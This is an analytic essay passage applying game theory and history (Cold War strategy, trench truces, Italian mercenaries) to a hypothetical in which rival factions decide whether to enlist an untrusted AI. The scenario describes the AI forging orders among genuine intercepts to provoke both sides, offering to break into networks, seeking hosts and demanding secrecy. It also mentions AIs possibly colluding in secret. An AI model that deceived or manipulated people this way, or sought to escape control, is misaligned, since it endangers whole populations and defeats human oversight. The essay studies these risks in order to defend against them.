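Strategists used the same threshold during the Cold War. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called it the "critical risk", the probability of an American nuclear attack above which Soviet leaders would do better to strike than to wait. Ellsberg assumed that a first strike had the same value whether or not the other side had been about to attack, which makes T equal to P and reduces the formula to (R − T)/(R − S). One use of it was to criticise a plan to put American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. A Soviet surprise attack could destroy them on the ground, so they would do little to deter one. But they could do great damage if America fired first,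 so waiting would become more dangerous for Soviet leaders, who would need less evidence of an American attack before launching their own. Missiles in submarines were better because they could survive an attack without adding much to America's ability to strike first.

A government that prepares a guarded building "in case the province enlists first" is in a similar position to the missile planners. The building does reduce what the province could gain by going first, because the government could respond overnight. But the province sees only that the government could enlist tomorrow. Strengthening the telephone network that the AI has offered to break into would be more like the submarines, because it makes abstaining safer for the government without threatening anyone.

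The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) also argued, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, that the fear of being exploited, and so ending up with S, drives rivals apart more than anything else. Hunters who will starve unless they eat today may chase the hare even if they prefer venison and trust their companions. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does. The *q* model has so far assumed that losing is as bad as winning is good. If losing is three times as bad, the tipping belief at *q* = 0.2 drops from 0.56 to 0.38. If a guarantee made losing no worse than the present situation, the tipping belief would rise to 0.71. Jervis's example of such a guarantee was a proposal to promise white Rhodesians fair payment for their property if they left the country. It might have persuaded more of them to stay, because nobody would have needed to rush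 to be among the first to leave.

### Fear of the other side's fear

The formula does not show where *e* comes from. A rival that wants to abstain would enlist only out of fear that the first side will enlist out of fear. Schelling (1980) examined this circle in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy if the burglar left quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects the burglar to, and either of them may fire in self-defence.

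Schelling asked whether these suspicions would build on one another between two people who calculate correctly. In his first model, each player has a known probability of attacking when it shouldn't, whether through madness, a mistake or an accident. Peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. With these values, a player does better by attacking if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to attack. If each has a 20 per cent chance of attacking irrationally, neither attacks on purpose, because each knows that the other has made the same calculation and so has no reason to raise its estimate of the danger. If the chance is 80 per cent for one player and 20 per cent for the other, the more reliable player attacks in self-defence, the other foresees this, and both attack. In this model, the risk either stays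 at its original level or jumps to certainty.

This is mildly encouraging for the two commands. If both know that the chance of a reckless enlistment is below both their tipping beliefs, further guesses about what the other believes give neither side more reason to enlist. It also means that a situation can look stable until a small change in one number makes it unstable.

That change can come from repeated turns. Schelling also let the players move in turn, with a fresh chance of irrational attack at every move. With the same payoffs and a 5 per cent chance each time, the total chance that the other player will attack irrationally passes one half when that player has fourteen turns left. Whoever moves first then attacks at once. A ceasefire that lasts for years gives each side many such turns, but the result applies to enlistment only if a faction that enlists AI second has no time to catch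 up.

Suspicion builds by degrees among people who react nervously instead of calculating. Suppose that each side's probability of enlisting is 5 per cent plus 80 per cent of the probability it sees of the other enlisting. Both then settle at 25 per cent. If the 80 per cent is raised to 95, both become certain to enlist. A war cabinet is a committee whose members have different thresholds for enlisting and whose majority depends partly on who turns up to vote. Schelling thought that these two features could make a committee behave this way even if every member was rational.

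Intelligence services can produce the same effect. A service has to decide how much evidence it needs before it reports that the rival has enlisted. If it requires less, it will miss fewer real enlistments but raise more false alarms, and a false alarm can lead its own side to enlist. The rival then has more to fear and lowers its own standard of evidence. Schelling showed that two sides adjusting to each other like this can both end up worse off than if they had agreed to be less alert. If they posed equal risks to each other and had to have identical warning systems, they would do best with none. Such an agreement would be hard to check, because it depends on how long an officer will wait to be sure. Schelling therefore preferred visible measures, such as limiting one's own capacity for surprise or paying to improve the enemy's alarm system. An accident that looks deliberate can also set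 off the process, as the raids of August 1940 did.

In a closing note, Schelling mentioned work by Arthur Lee Burns on "catalytic" war, in which a third party provokes two others into fighting by an act that either might have committed. In the enlistment dilemma, the third party is the AI itself. It wants two hosts, so it gains if each side overestimates the other's readiness to accept. If *q* is 0.2, it would have to convince each command that the other was more likely than not to enlist. If *q* is 0.12, a hint might suffice. The AI has already earned some credibility by sending genuine intercepts, so one forged order among them could be enough. The commands' best protection would be a direct line to each other that doesn't run through any system the AI can reach.

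### A few hostile rivals among many frightened ones

Schelling's players know how reliable the other is, but real leaders have to guess at their rival's intentions. The economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström analysed that case in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004). Nearly every type of leader in their model wants neither side to arm, but will arm if the other does. A small minority will arm whatever happens, and neither leader can see which type the other is. Baliga and Sjöström found conditions under which the only equilibrium is one where every type of leader arms.

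A small hostile minority can lead everyone to enlist. Suppose that 5 per cent of possible leaders would enlist regardless, and that the tipping beliefs of the other 95 per cent are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. Fear of the hostile minority leads those with tipping beliefs below 0.05 to enlist too, which raises the total to about 10 per cent. That frightens leaders with tipping beliefs up to 0.10, and the total rises to about 16 per cent. It keeps rising until everyone enlists, including leaders who would have tolerated an 85 per cent chance that their rival would enlist.

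The process continues only if, at each step, the share of leaders already enlisting is high enough to tip some of the others. If the same 95 per cent had tipping beliefs between 0.2 and 0.9, the hostile minority would frighten none of them into enlisting, and the total would remain at 5 per cent. In the *q* model, a tipping belief of 0.2 corresponds to an estimate of *q* a little above 0.12. Evidence that persuaded every non-hostile leader to put the danger at least that high could therefore prevent the process from starting, even if it did not change the hostile leaders' minds.

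Talk can also stop fear from spreading. Baliga and Sjöström let the leaders exchange messages that don't bind them or directly affect their payoffs. If hostile leaders are rare enough, there is then an equilibrium in which an arms race is very unlikely. The messages separate out the moderately aggressive leaders, who would otherwise spread fear of the few hostile ones to everyone else. But the arms-race equilibrium also remains, because leaders who expect the messages to be worthless will ignore them.

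Verbal assurances are less effective with a rival who would lie to be the only side to enlist. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting its partner. A state needs a minimum amount of this trust before it can cooperate. If a trustworthy rival always abstains and an untrustworthy one always enlists, that minimum is one minus the tipping belief, which is 0.44 at *q* = 0.2 and 0.81 at *q* = 0.12. A state can raise its rival's trust with a gesture that an untrustworthy state would consider too great a sacrifice. Kydd's main historical case is the end of the Cold War, when Mikhail Gorbachev made concessions that a Soviet leader planning aggression would have had little reason to make.

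The *q* model gives an idea of how much the government has to give up when it makes the gesture. Suppose that the province will abstain if the government makes the gesture and enlist otherwise. A government that puts *q* at 0.05 and plans to cheat would get T instead of P by making it, a gain of 0.95. An honest government that puts *q* at 0.2 would get R instead of P, a gain of 1.8. Only the honest government would make a gesture that meant giving up more than 0.95 but less than 1.8. For example, it might dismantle the only data centre that could house the AI, even though its own army used it. If the honest government put *q* at 0.12, its gain would be only 1.08, so the sacrifice would have to fall in the narrow range between 0.95 and 1.08. Reassurance through sacrifice therefore works best between sides that are both very frightened of the AI.

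### Reassure the rival or threaten it?

Jervis defined the security dilemma as a situation in which many of the ways a state makes itself safer make others less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could cut off Germany's trade and colonies. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) he described how such fears can grow. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. The "Deterrence Model"*, a handout from a 2017 course on American foreign policy, summarises the argument. One side threatens or punishes the other, expecting better behaviour. The other becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse. The first concludes that it was too gentle and punishes harder. Two sides with minor differences can end up at war this way.

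Leaders in a spiral usually don't see their own part in it. They believe circumstances forced them to act and assume the other side knows this, so they mistake its reaction for unprovoked malice. The handout adds that patriotic schoolbooks make the problem worse, because citizens who have never learned what their country did to its neighbours cannot understand the neighbours' fear. In the ceasefire case, the government might threaten to bomb any building where the province hosts the AI, and would regard the threat as a way to enforce restraint. The province might see the threat as an excuse for a bombing campaign and decide it needed the AI to survive one.

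Leaders can also fail to consider restraint at all. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The writer considered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but never the possibility that neither would, and recommended building. Once R is missing from the table, enlisting looks prudent. Jervis also warned that leaders in the last stages of a deep conflict may come to see war as inevitable and a first strike as the only way to limit the destruction. Their *e* is then 1, which is above every tipping belief in the table.

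Spirals can occur without misperception. Other MIT OpenCourseWare notes reserve the term "spiral model" for conflicts fed by misperception and treat those that come from competition for security separately. Better understanding could resolve the first kind. In Schelling's model, though, both players understand each other perfectly and still attack if the risk is high enough, so preventing an attack would require changing the payoffs or the risk itself.

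The deterrence model gives the opposite advice. According to the handout, a state that makes concessions may convince an aggressor that threats work. The aggressor then demands more and stops believing its opponent's warnings, so when the opponent stands firm, the aggressor goes too far and starts a war. A government that dismantled its data centre to reassure such a province would make the province's decision easier, because the province could enlist the AI knowing that the government would take months to respond.

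The handout suggests several ways to decide which model applies. Standing firm is safest when the rival has large hidden aims and knows it, because such a rival will read any concession as weakness. It is riskier when the rival is aggressive but sees itself as a victim. Concessions are more dangerous if the rival is strong, if its demands have no fair basis, or if they give it something it can use to demand more. A pledge not to use the AI does fairly well on the last test because it gives the rival no territory or weapons, but a side that keeps its pledge while the rival secretly enlists the AI could lose a great deal.

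The payoffs suggest another test. A frightened rival wants protection against S, so it should value anything that makes abstaining safer, such as mutual inspections or evidence of how the AI has behaved elsewhere. A rival tempted by T should be keen to inspect others but reluctant to be inspected. But a frightened army may refuse inspections because they would reveal where its troops are, and a patient cheat may accept them. In a passage from the 1976 book, quoted in a set of study notes called the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, Jervis urged people who argue over such policies to ask what conduct by the adversary would count as evidence. A command would do well to write down its answer before its first gesture, when it has less reason to interpret everything as confirmation.

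Both errors are possible, so small steps are usually better than large ones. A faction can concede something it can do without and watch what happens. But a small concession may put too little at stake to distinguish an honest rival from a liar, and there may not be time for many of them during a war.

### What people did in a laboratory race

Most of this is theory, but Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online and paired them as rival companies; the main regressions included 338 of them. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five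 rounds, then had a one-in-five chance of ending each round. The player in front at the end won 100 units.

At the end of the race, a winner or a player tied for first place could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The probability was the share of that player's choices that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and that a separate test of willingness to gamble would predict who played unsafely. The data supported neither prediction, and there was almost no difference in how safely the 60 and 90 per cent groups played.

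They then looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to match their opponents. In the fullest regression, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by more than 80 per cent if the player's own last move had been safe and the race was at an average position. Players who were behind also took more risks, but the evidence for this is weaker. It is statistically significant only in a version that takes first-round choices into account, and then only for rounds after both had played safely. In the type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, even the effect of the opponent's last move narrowly misses significance. They present these findings as exploratory and warn against reading them as cause and effect.

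A larger problem with applying the experiment to enlistment is that each player's risk was private. A player who chose unsafe development threatened the opponent only as a competitor, and two players who both chose it earned more in that round than two who both chose safe development. Nothing in the game corresponds to an AI that turns on both sides, so the experiment can't show whether the risk of a shared catastrophe would make people hold back. It does suggest that people respond more to what a rival has just done than to a stated level of risk, which is a problem for a pledge that relies on a high *q* alone. If people respond the same way in war, a single visible enlistment may influence the other command more than a careful estimate of the danger.

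### What AI advisers might recommend

Commanders may well ask an AI they already use whether to accept the offer. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same two-player race, each against itself. Over the first five rounds, people had played unsafely 56 per cent of the time. The models ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 and Claude Opus 5 at 33. Most of the models kept to a narrow range of behaviour, whereas people varied a great deal.

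Instructions mattered even more than the choice of model. Pham and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt describing the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. A general who tells an AI adviser to "be bold" may therefore be determining its advice.

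It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues gave a comprehension test to Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 per cent. Larger models may do much better. The results are exploratory, and the risk was again private.

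Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, come closer to the enlistment dilemma. They used an AI to turn entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 stories, each with the structure of a known game, then asked 15 models what to do. In one story, a defence minister must choose between limits on autonomous weapons and rapid deployment, while a rival faces the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast chose rapid deployment and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits. Across all the games, the models reached the best joint outcome 61 per cent of the time. The table gives the average and some of the more extreme results, again with each model playing against itself.

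| Best joint outcome reached | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |
| Average of 15 models | 47% | 57% |

The assurance column matters most here, and even in that game the models failed in 43 per cent of cases. Each side would defect about 22 per cent of the time if every failure came from just one side defecting, or 43 per cent if both always defected together. Both figures are above the tipping belief for *q* = 0.12 and below the one for *q* = 0.2. Two commands that each knew their rival was taking advice from an average model could therefore abstain with confidence if they thought the AI very dangerous, but not if they thought it moderately dangerous.

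How the officers worded their question would also affect the advice. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, the models made the choice that was best for both sides less often in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, by 10.6 percentage points on average. When only the numbers were left, the models chose the selfish equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma about 91 per cent of the time. A staff officer who reduces the AI's offer to a payoff table before consulting an adviser may get a more aggressive answer than one who describes what could happen to the population.

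Cobben and colleagues also tested several remedies on six of the models. The best was a trusted mediator who gave each side private recommendations, which raised the share of good joint outcomes by 31 percentage points. Two factions at war would have trouble agreeing on a mediator, and the AI that wrote to them both might offer to be one. Messages between the players helped on average, but in the game of chicken they raised the rate of mutual disaster from 6 to 26 per cent, and contracts raised it to 38. The models often went straight ahead when told that the other side would give way. Factions whose AIs secretly collude may be playing chicken without knowing it, and a province's promise not to use its AI could then persuade the government to enlist one.

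## Can reciprocity work if the contest is decided only once?

If the ceasefire holds, the two commands will face each other for years, and each can make its restraint depend on what the other has done so far. Repeated dealings of this kind can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma. But they work only if the side that has been cheated can still respond, and a powerful AI might prevent it from responding.

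### How repetition restrains a cheat

Suppose the commands choose afresh every month. Each abstains until the other enlists, and from then on enlists for good, a strategy that game theorists call the grim trigger. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight a faction gives to next month's payoff compared with this month's. It is below 1 because leaders care less about later payoffs and because the contest may end before they arrive. Getting R every month is then worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A faction that enlists gets T this month and P in every month after that, worth T + δP/(1 − δ) in all. Abstaining is at least as good when

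δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

At *q* = 0.05, where the factions are in a prisoner's dilemma, T is 0.5, R is 0 and P is −0.45. The threshold is then about 0.53, so next month has to matter slightly more than half as much as this one. This assumes that the same factions can suffer more than one catastrophe. If the first catastrophe ends the game, the threshold rises only to 0.55.

The argument also works only if the contest has no known last month. If both commands know that it ends in December, neither has anything to lose by enlisting the AI that month. Neither can then reward the other for holding back in November, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month.

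Now suppose that a faction that enlists alone wins outright with probability *h*. Its victory ends the contest, so nobody retaliates, and all later payoffs are zero. It therefore faces punishment only with probability 1 − *h*, and the condition becomes δ ≥ T/(T − (1 − *h*)P). The last column of the table shows how long the commands would have to expect the contest to last, on average, if they discounted the future only because it might end.

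| Chance that a lone enlister wins outright (*h*) | Lowest δ that sustains restraint | Expected length of contest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 2 months |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 3 months |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 12 months |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 112 months |
| 1 | None | – |

These figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows *h* for any real AI. But they show that reciprocity can survive a fairly high chance of a knockout if both sides expect a long contest, and that it fails completely only when the knockout is certain. If victory also brought the winner benefits in later months, cheating would be more tempting than the table suggests.

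### Tournaments and trenches

The best-known account of reciprocity comes from the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*. He invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with T, R, P and S worth 5, 3, 1 and 0. Fourteen entries and a program that moved at random played one another in a round robin. The winner was the simplest entry, tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto. It cooperates on the first move and then copies its opponent's last move. A second tournament drew 62 entries from six countries. The entrants knew the earlier results and some tried to improve on tit for tat, but tit for tat won again.

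Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to four properties: it is never the first to defect, it retaliates at once, it forgives, and opponents can easily work out what it is doing. It never scores more than its opponent in a single game, but it won the tournaments by doing fairly well with almost everybody. Losing the first exchange with a cheat mattered little because so many more followed. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) give the chance of a further move in the second tournament as 0.99654, so an average game lasted nearly 300 moves. With these payoffs, a grim trigger, which answers one defection by defecting forever, can sustain cooperation when that chance (δ) is only 0.5.

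Axelrod also states the assumption that no player can eliminate the other or leave the game, which amounts to setting *h* at zero. But tit for tat retaliates only after the other side defects, so a faction that plays it against an enemy with a decisive AI may lose the war before it can respond.

Axelrod's main historical example, the tacit truces on the Western Front in the First World War, satisfies the assumption. His account in *Excerpts from The Evolution of Cooperation* relies on a study by the sociologist Tony Ashworth, who had collected diaries, letters and memoirs from almost all of the 57 British divisions. Once the front had settled, the same battalions faced each other across 100 to 400 yards for long periods. Firing stopped while both sides fetched their rations, or when heavy rain made an attack impossible, and sometimes did not resume when the weather improved. German snipers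 shot holes in cottage walls to show what they could do if provoked. A unit that broke an understanding could expect two or three grenades in return for each of its own.

The generals wanted the fighting to continue and suppressed open truces with courts martial, but they couldn't tell which soldiers were aiming to miss. One unit kept a coil of enemy wire and sent a piece to headquarters whenever it was asked to prove it had patrolled. According to Axelrod, the system was finally destroyed by trench raids, which headquarters could both order and check. A raid produced either prisoners or casualties, which nobody could fake. Each raid also left both sides expecting another, without knowing when or where.

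No battalion could have won the war in one afternoon of shooting, and one that came under surprise fire could shoot back the next day. The generals saw the war differently, particularly the Allied command, which believed that equal losses would exhaust Germany first and so had little interest in a truce that spared both sides. Factions that expect an AI to decide their war are closer to the generals' position than to the battalions'.

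A writer for Good Authority, a political science website, thinks Axelrod was wrong to apply the prisoner's dilemma to the trenches, and notes that Joanne Gowa made the same criticism in a 1986 review. Axelrod assumed that a battalion gains by shooting to kill whatever the enemy does, because a weakened enemy will be less dangerous in the next big battle. But a soldier who shoots may give away his position, and killing one more German does little to improve his own chances of survival. If he was better off holding his fire anyway, the truces are better evidence that enemies who both want quiet can arrange it than that the threat of retaliation can restrain a side that would gain by cheating.

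Axelrod and the political scientist Robert Keohane extended the theory to relations between governments in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985). They argued that the shadow of the future is more effective when governments plan far ahead, when the stakes stay similar over time, and when each side learns quickly and reliably what the other has done. Trade usually meets these conditions, because both partners expect to go on trading. Cooperation on security is harder, because a successful surprise attack can leave the victim unable to respond. The stakes of enlisting an AI are also uneven, so a hundred months of restraint over minor offers may reveal little about what a command will do when the AI offers it victory in the war.

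### What a long future cannot fix

A long future can also make a pledge harder to reach. James Fearon, whose work on failed bargains informs Redwood Research's proposal for deals with AIs, argued this in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). Two sides must agree on terms before they can enforce them. If they expect the agreement to last, better terms are worth more, so each side has a stronger reason to hold out for them. Some stand-offs that look like a failure of trust may be disputes over who gets the better deal.

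Rival sides can disagree about the terms of a pledge to abstain, such as which of the AIs already in use count as untrusted and whose computers the inspectors see first. Suppose there are two versions of the pledge, each worth 3 a month to the side it favours and 1 to the other, and neither side gets anything until one gives in. In a simple war-of-attrition model, two equally patient sides take about 10 months on average to agree if they discount the future by 10 per cent a month, and about 100 months if they discount it by 1 per cent. Patience would help them keep the pledge, but it also delays agreement, and either side could enlist the AI in the meantime.

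Fearon had described a different obstacle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). A side that is about to become stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength. Suppose a government has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war with a province over some territory this year but only a 30 per cent chance next year, and that a war at either time costs it a tenth of the territory's value. Fighting is worth 0.6 of that value to the government now and 0.2 later, so the province need offer it only 0.2 once the balance has shifted. If this year accounts for a tenth of the territory's total value, the province could give up all of this year's share and the government would still get only 0.28, less than the 0.6 it expects from fighting now.

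An untrusted AI could cause such a shift within weeks. A government that expects the province to enlist one may therefore attack, or enlist one first, even if it has no doubt about the province's present intentions. Reciprocity offers little protection because by the time the government needed to retaliate, it would have lost the means to do so. Caring more about the future makes this problem worse, since more of the territory's value then comes after the shift.

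### What people do when they meet again

Dal Bó and Fréchette tested the threshold against the choices of 2,415 people in experiments from 15 papers. In the repeated games, a random draw after each round decided whether a pair would continue, so the chance of another round was δ. When a game ended, the participants started another with new partners. By their seventh game, 49 per cent cooperated in the first round when δ was high enough to sustain cooperation in theory, compared with 14 per cent when it was not.

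Repetition clearly helped, but cooperation in experiments above the threshold still ranged from hardly anyone to nearly everyone. Part of the explanation is S, which does not appear in the threshold because the formula assumes that the other side will abstain at first. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore consider a stricter test, in which a player thinks its partner is equally likely to follow the grim trigger or to defect every time. In the notation used here, cooperation passes if δ is at least (T − R + P − S)/(T − S). With the payoffs at *q* = 0.05, including an S of −1.4, the threshold rises from 0.53 to 0.76. People cooperated more often in experiments that passed this test, but cooperation rates were high only when δ was well above the stricter threshold.

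The effect of δ also grew with practice. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 would increase first-round cooperation from 49 to 62 per cent in people's first game, and from 20 to 81 per cent in their fifteenth. Two commands that fight only one war get no practice games, so the first-game estimate is probably the better guide. Their officers may also bring habits from earlier conflicts. In the experiments, people were 12 percentage points more likely to open by cooperating if their previous partner had done so.

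When players know which round is the last, theory predicts that they will never cooperate. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) re-analysed five earlier experiments and reported a new one, in which people played 20 or 30 games of either four or eight rounds each. People instead learned to cooperate up to a certain round and then defect. In the version most favourable to cooperation, with eight rounds and a modest temptation to defect, first-round cooperation rose with experience to nearly 90 per cent, while last-round cooperation soon collapsed. The point at which cooperation usually broke down moved about one round earlier for every ten games played.

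In simulations based on those players, Embrey and colleagues found that first-round cooperation could stay above 80 per cent for a very long time in one version, but soon fell below 10 per cent in the other three. A pledge with a known deadline therefore need not fail from the start, provided that cheating gains little and restraint is valuable. The danger grows as the deadline approaches, so if both commands believe that a decisive AI will be ready next spring, the months just before may be the riskiest, even after years of good behaviour.

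None of these experiments let a player eliminate a partner. The chance of another round was the same whatever the players did, so the results describe reciprocity when *h* is zero.

### A race with a final round

Abraham and colleagues' model of the race to AGI has a decisive ending. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to develop AGI gets *A* and the other gets a smaller amount, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for the added risk of catastrophe.

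When the countries choose only once, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(A − B) is greater than *c*, and an assurance game if it is smaller. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and *x* is 0.25. Accelerating alone is then worth an extra 2, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is 1 and an assurance game if *c* is 3.

In the repeated version, AGI fails to arrive in each round with probability *p*, and the countries then earn something from ordinary progress before choosing again. Each earns C if both keep to the normal pace and D if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns F. Once AGI arrives, the game is over. If each country responds to acceleration by accelerating for good, the condition for restraint simplifies to

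*c* + (C − D)*p*/(1 − *p*) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) + *p*(F − D).

The left side is what a player gives up by cheating: safety from the catastrophe and the higher returns from restraint until AGI arrives. The right side is what it gains in the round when it cheats. In the prisoner's dilemma above, with *c* = 1, C = 1, D = 0.5 and F = 1.5, restraint holds if AGI has less than a 50% chance of arriving in each round. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, when getting there first brings only a limited advantage, when the shared danger is large and when restraint brings high returns in the meantime. They add that countries need ways to verify what their rivals are doing, because nobody can punish a breach that goes unnoticed.

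For the two commands, this is a reason to make the ceasefire worth keeping, perhaps through trade or the return of prisoners. A pledge that brings no benefit until it prevents a catastrophe has to rely on *c* alone. In the model, the loser still receives B, because a country that comes second can adopt the other's technology, whereas a defeated province may receive nothing. The model also keeps *p* the same whatever the countries do, so a country that cheats improves its chance of coming first without bringing the end any closer, but a faction that enlists a decisive AI improves its chance of winning and also brings the end closer.

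RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* also starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Later versions of the model add repeated play, "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Sabotage is an awkward punishment for the two commands to rely on, because an attack on a data centre could look like the start of a war.

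### Making the contest less decisive

One remedy is to divide a large decision into small ones. Axelrod recommended splitting disarmament treaties into many stages, so that either side can stop before giving up much if it catches the other cheating. His example was Israel's withdrawal from the Sinai after the 1973 war, which Henry Kissinger arranged in steps that matched Egyptian moves towards normal relations.

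Suppose the commands give next year 80 per cent of the weight they give this year, and that a side that alone enlists the AI for a year has a 90 per cent chance of outright victory. Their δ of 0.8 is below the threshold of 0.92, so restraint fails. If they can divide the year into monthly steps, each with proportionally smaller payoffs and about a 17 per cent chance of victory, the threshold falls to 0.57. Their δ rises to 0.98, because they discount a month's wait less than a year's. Each month, both sides might disconnect a few of the computers that could host the AI and let the other side's engineers watch.

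Reciprocity can work in a contest decided only once if, and only if, the AI's help comes in small pieces and the rival can see each piece. The AI has some control over both conditions, because it can refuse minor tasks and offer one operation that would win the war overnight, or ask for secrecy as a condition of its help.

Another approach is to make sure the victim of a first move can still fight. Reducing *h* from 0.9 to 0.5 lowers the threshold from 0.92 to 0.69 with nothing else changed. Spare command posts, written orders and radios that don't depend on the telephone network would all help, and the other side should know they exist, just as the German snipers wanted the British to see their marksmanship. Armies that kept poison gas in reserve threatened to retaliate in kind, but here ordinary weapons or a blockade would be safer punishments than enlisting the AI in return, if they were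 strong enough to hurt.

Outside parties can help even if the victim cannot survive. Suppose *h* is 1, but neighbouring states will impose a lasting penalty on whichever side wins with the AI's help. The winner's later payoffs are then negative instead of zero. With δ at 0.9, a loss of about 0.06 a month outweighs a temptation of 0.5. The neighbours could refuse to trade with the winner or to recognise its government. Customers and regulators could penalise a company in similar ways.

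*Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of models in which many parties deal with one another, emphasises that cooperation depends on who deals with whom, what they know and which rewards and punishments are feasible. The neighbours would need to know that the winner had used the AI, and have a reason to punish the winner when trading with it would be more profitable. They would also have to commit to the punishment before the war was decided, because afterwards the winner and its AI could offer each of them a separate deal.

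## What happened when rivals all hired the same mercenaries, and did later bans work?

A dangerous outsider can split a group of neighbours by offering each of them a separate deal. This happened in fourteenth-century Italy, where companies of foreign soldiers hired themselves out to one city after another and plundered those that would not pay. The cities had good reason to distrust these soldiers but hired them anyway, often because a rival might. Several times, the cities pledged to stop hiring them.

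### The contract, and the price of refusing it

Cities hired soldiers largely because they lacked heavy cavalry. Armies came to depend on armoured horsemen as foot soldiers proved less effective, and few cities could raise many horsemen from their own population, according to an old history reproduced as *Italy Part Six*. Genoa, for example, hired the Count of Savoy with 200 horsemen. A lord who had seized power in a city also had reason not to arm its citizens, and many merchants preferred paying a tax to serving in the field. Later writers treated the practice as a symptom of moral decline. Caferro (2017), in *The Florentine Army in the Age of the Companies of Adventure*, criticises them for forgetting the realities of war.

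The supply of mercenaries grew after England and France made peace at Brétigny in 1360 and thousands of soldiers lost their jobs. Many joined "free companies", which answered to no government. *Italy and the companies of adventure in the fourteenth century* (Caferro, 1996) describes large, autonomous bands under elected captains, with chancellors, subordinate commanders and rules for sharing out loot. A city that hired one was dealing with an organisation that had its own aims and could outlast the contract.

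A mercenary captain, or *condottiero*, signed a contract called a *condotta*. It stated how many men and horses he had to bring, how long they would serve, what they would earn and how much of it the city would advance. It also settled who would replace dead horses and who would keep prisoners and booty. City officials inspected the troops at musters because a captain could profit by claiming pay for men he didn't have. In the fourteenth century the fixed term was often only a few months, with an option to renew. Some contracts also barred the captain from fighting his former employer for a certain time after he left. Even with these detailed terms, the captain still controlled the soldiers.

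A city that refused to hire a mercenary company was exposed in two ways. Its rival might hire the company instead, which is the S outcome in the payoff table. And a company that nobody hired lived by plunder and ransom, so the cities were not safe even if they all abstained.

This second danger changes the game. At *q* = 0.2, the *q* model gave an assurance game, with T at −1, R at 0 and P at −1.8. Suppose that raids by an unemployed company lower each city's payoff by 1.2, and that hiring the company stops the raids on the employer. R falls to −1.2, below T, so the cities are in a prisoner's dilemma again. If the raids lower payoffs by more than 1.8, each city would rather that both hired soldiers than that neither did. A pledge not to enlist an escaped AI has the same weakness if the AI can hurt both factions while neither employs it. The factions would also have to agree on what to do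 about the AI.

### John Hawkwood and his employers

The career of John Hawkwood, an English veteran of the war in France, shows how the market worked. In the winter of 1360–61 he was with a company that threatened Avignon, where the pope then lived. The pope paid the company 100,000 florins to leave and suggested it find work in Italy with the Marquis of Montferrat, who was fighting the Visconti, the ruling family of Milan. The bribe passed the danger on to others and started the Italian careers of Hawkwood and many of his comrades.

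| Years (approximate) | Hawkwood's main employer | Main opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1361–63 | Montferrat | Milan |
| 1363–64 | Pisa | Florence |
| 1368–72 | Milan | Florence and the pope |
| 1372–77 | The pope | Milan, then Florence and its allies |
| 1377–79 | Florence and Milan | The pope, then Verona |
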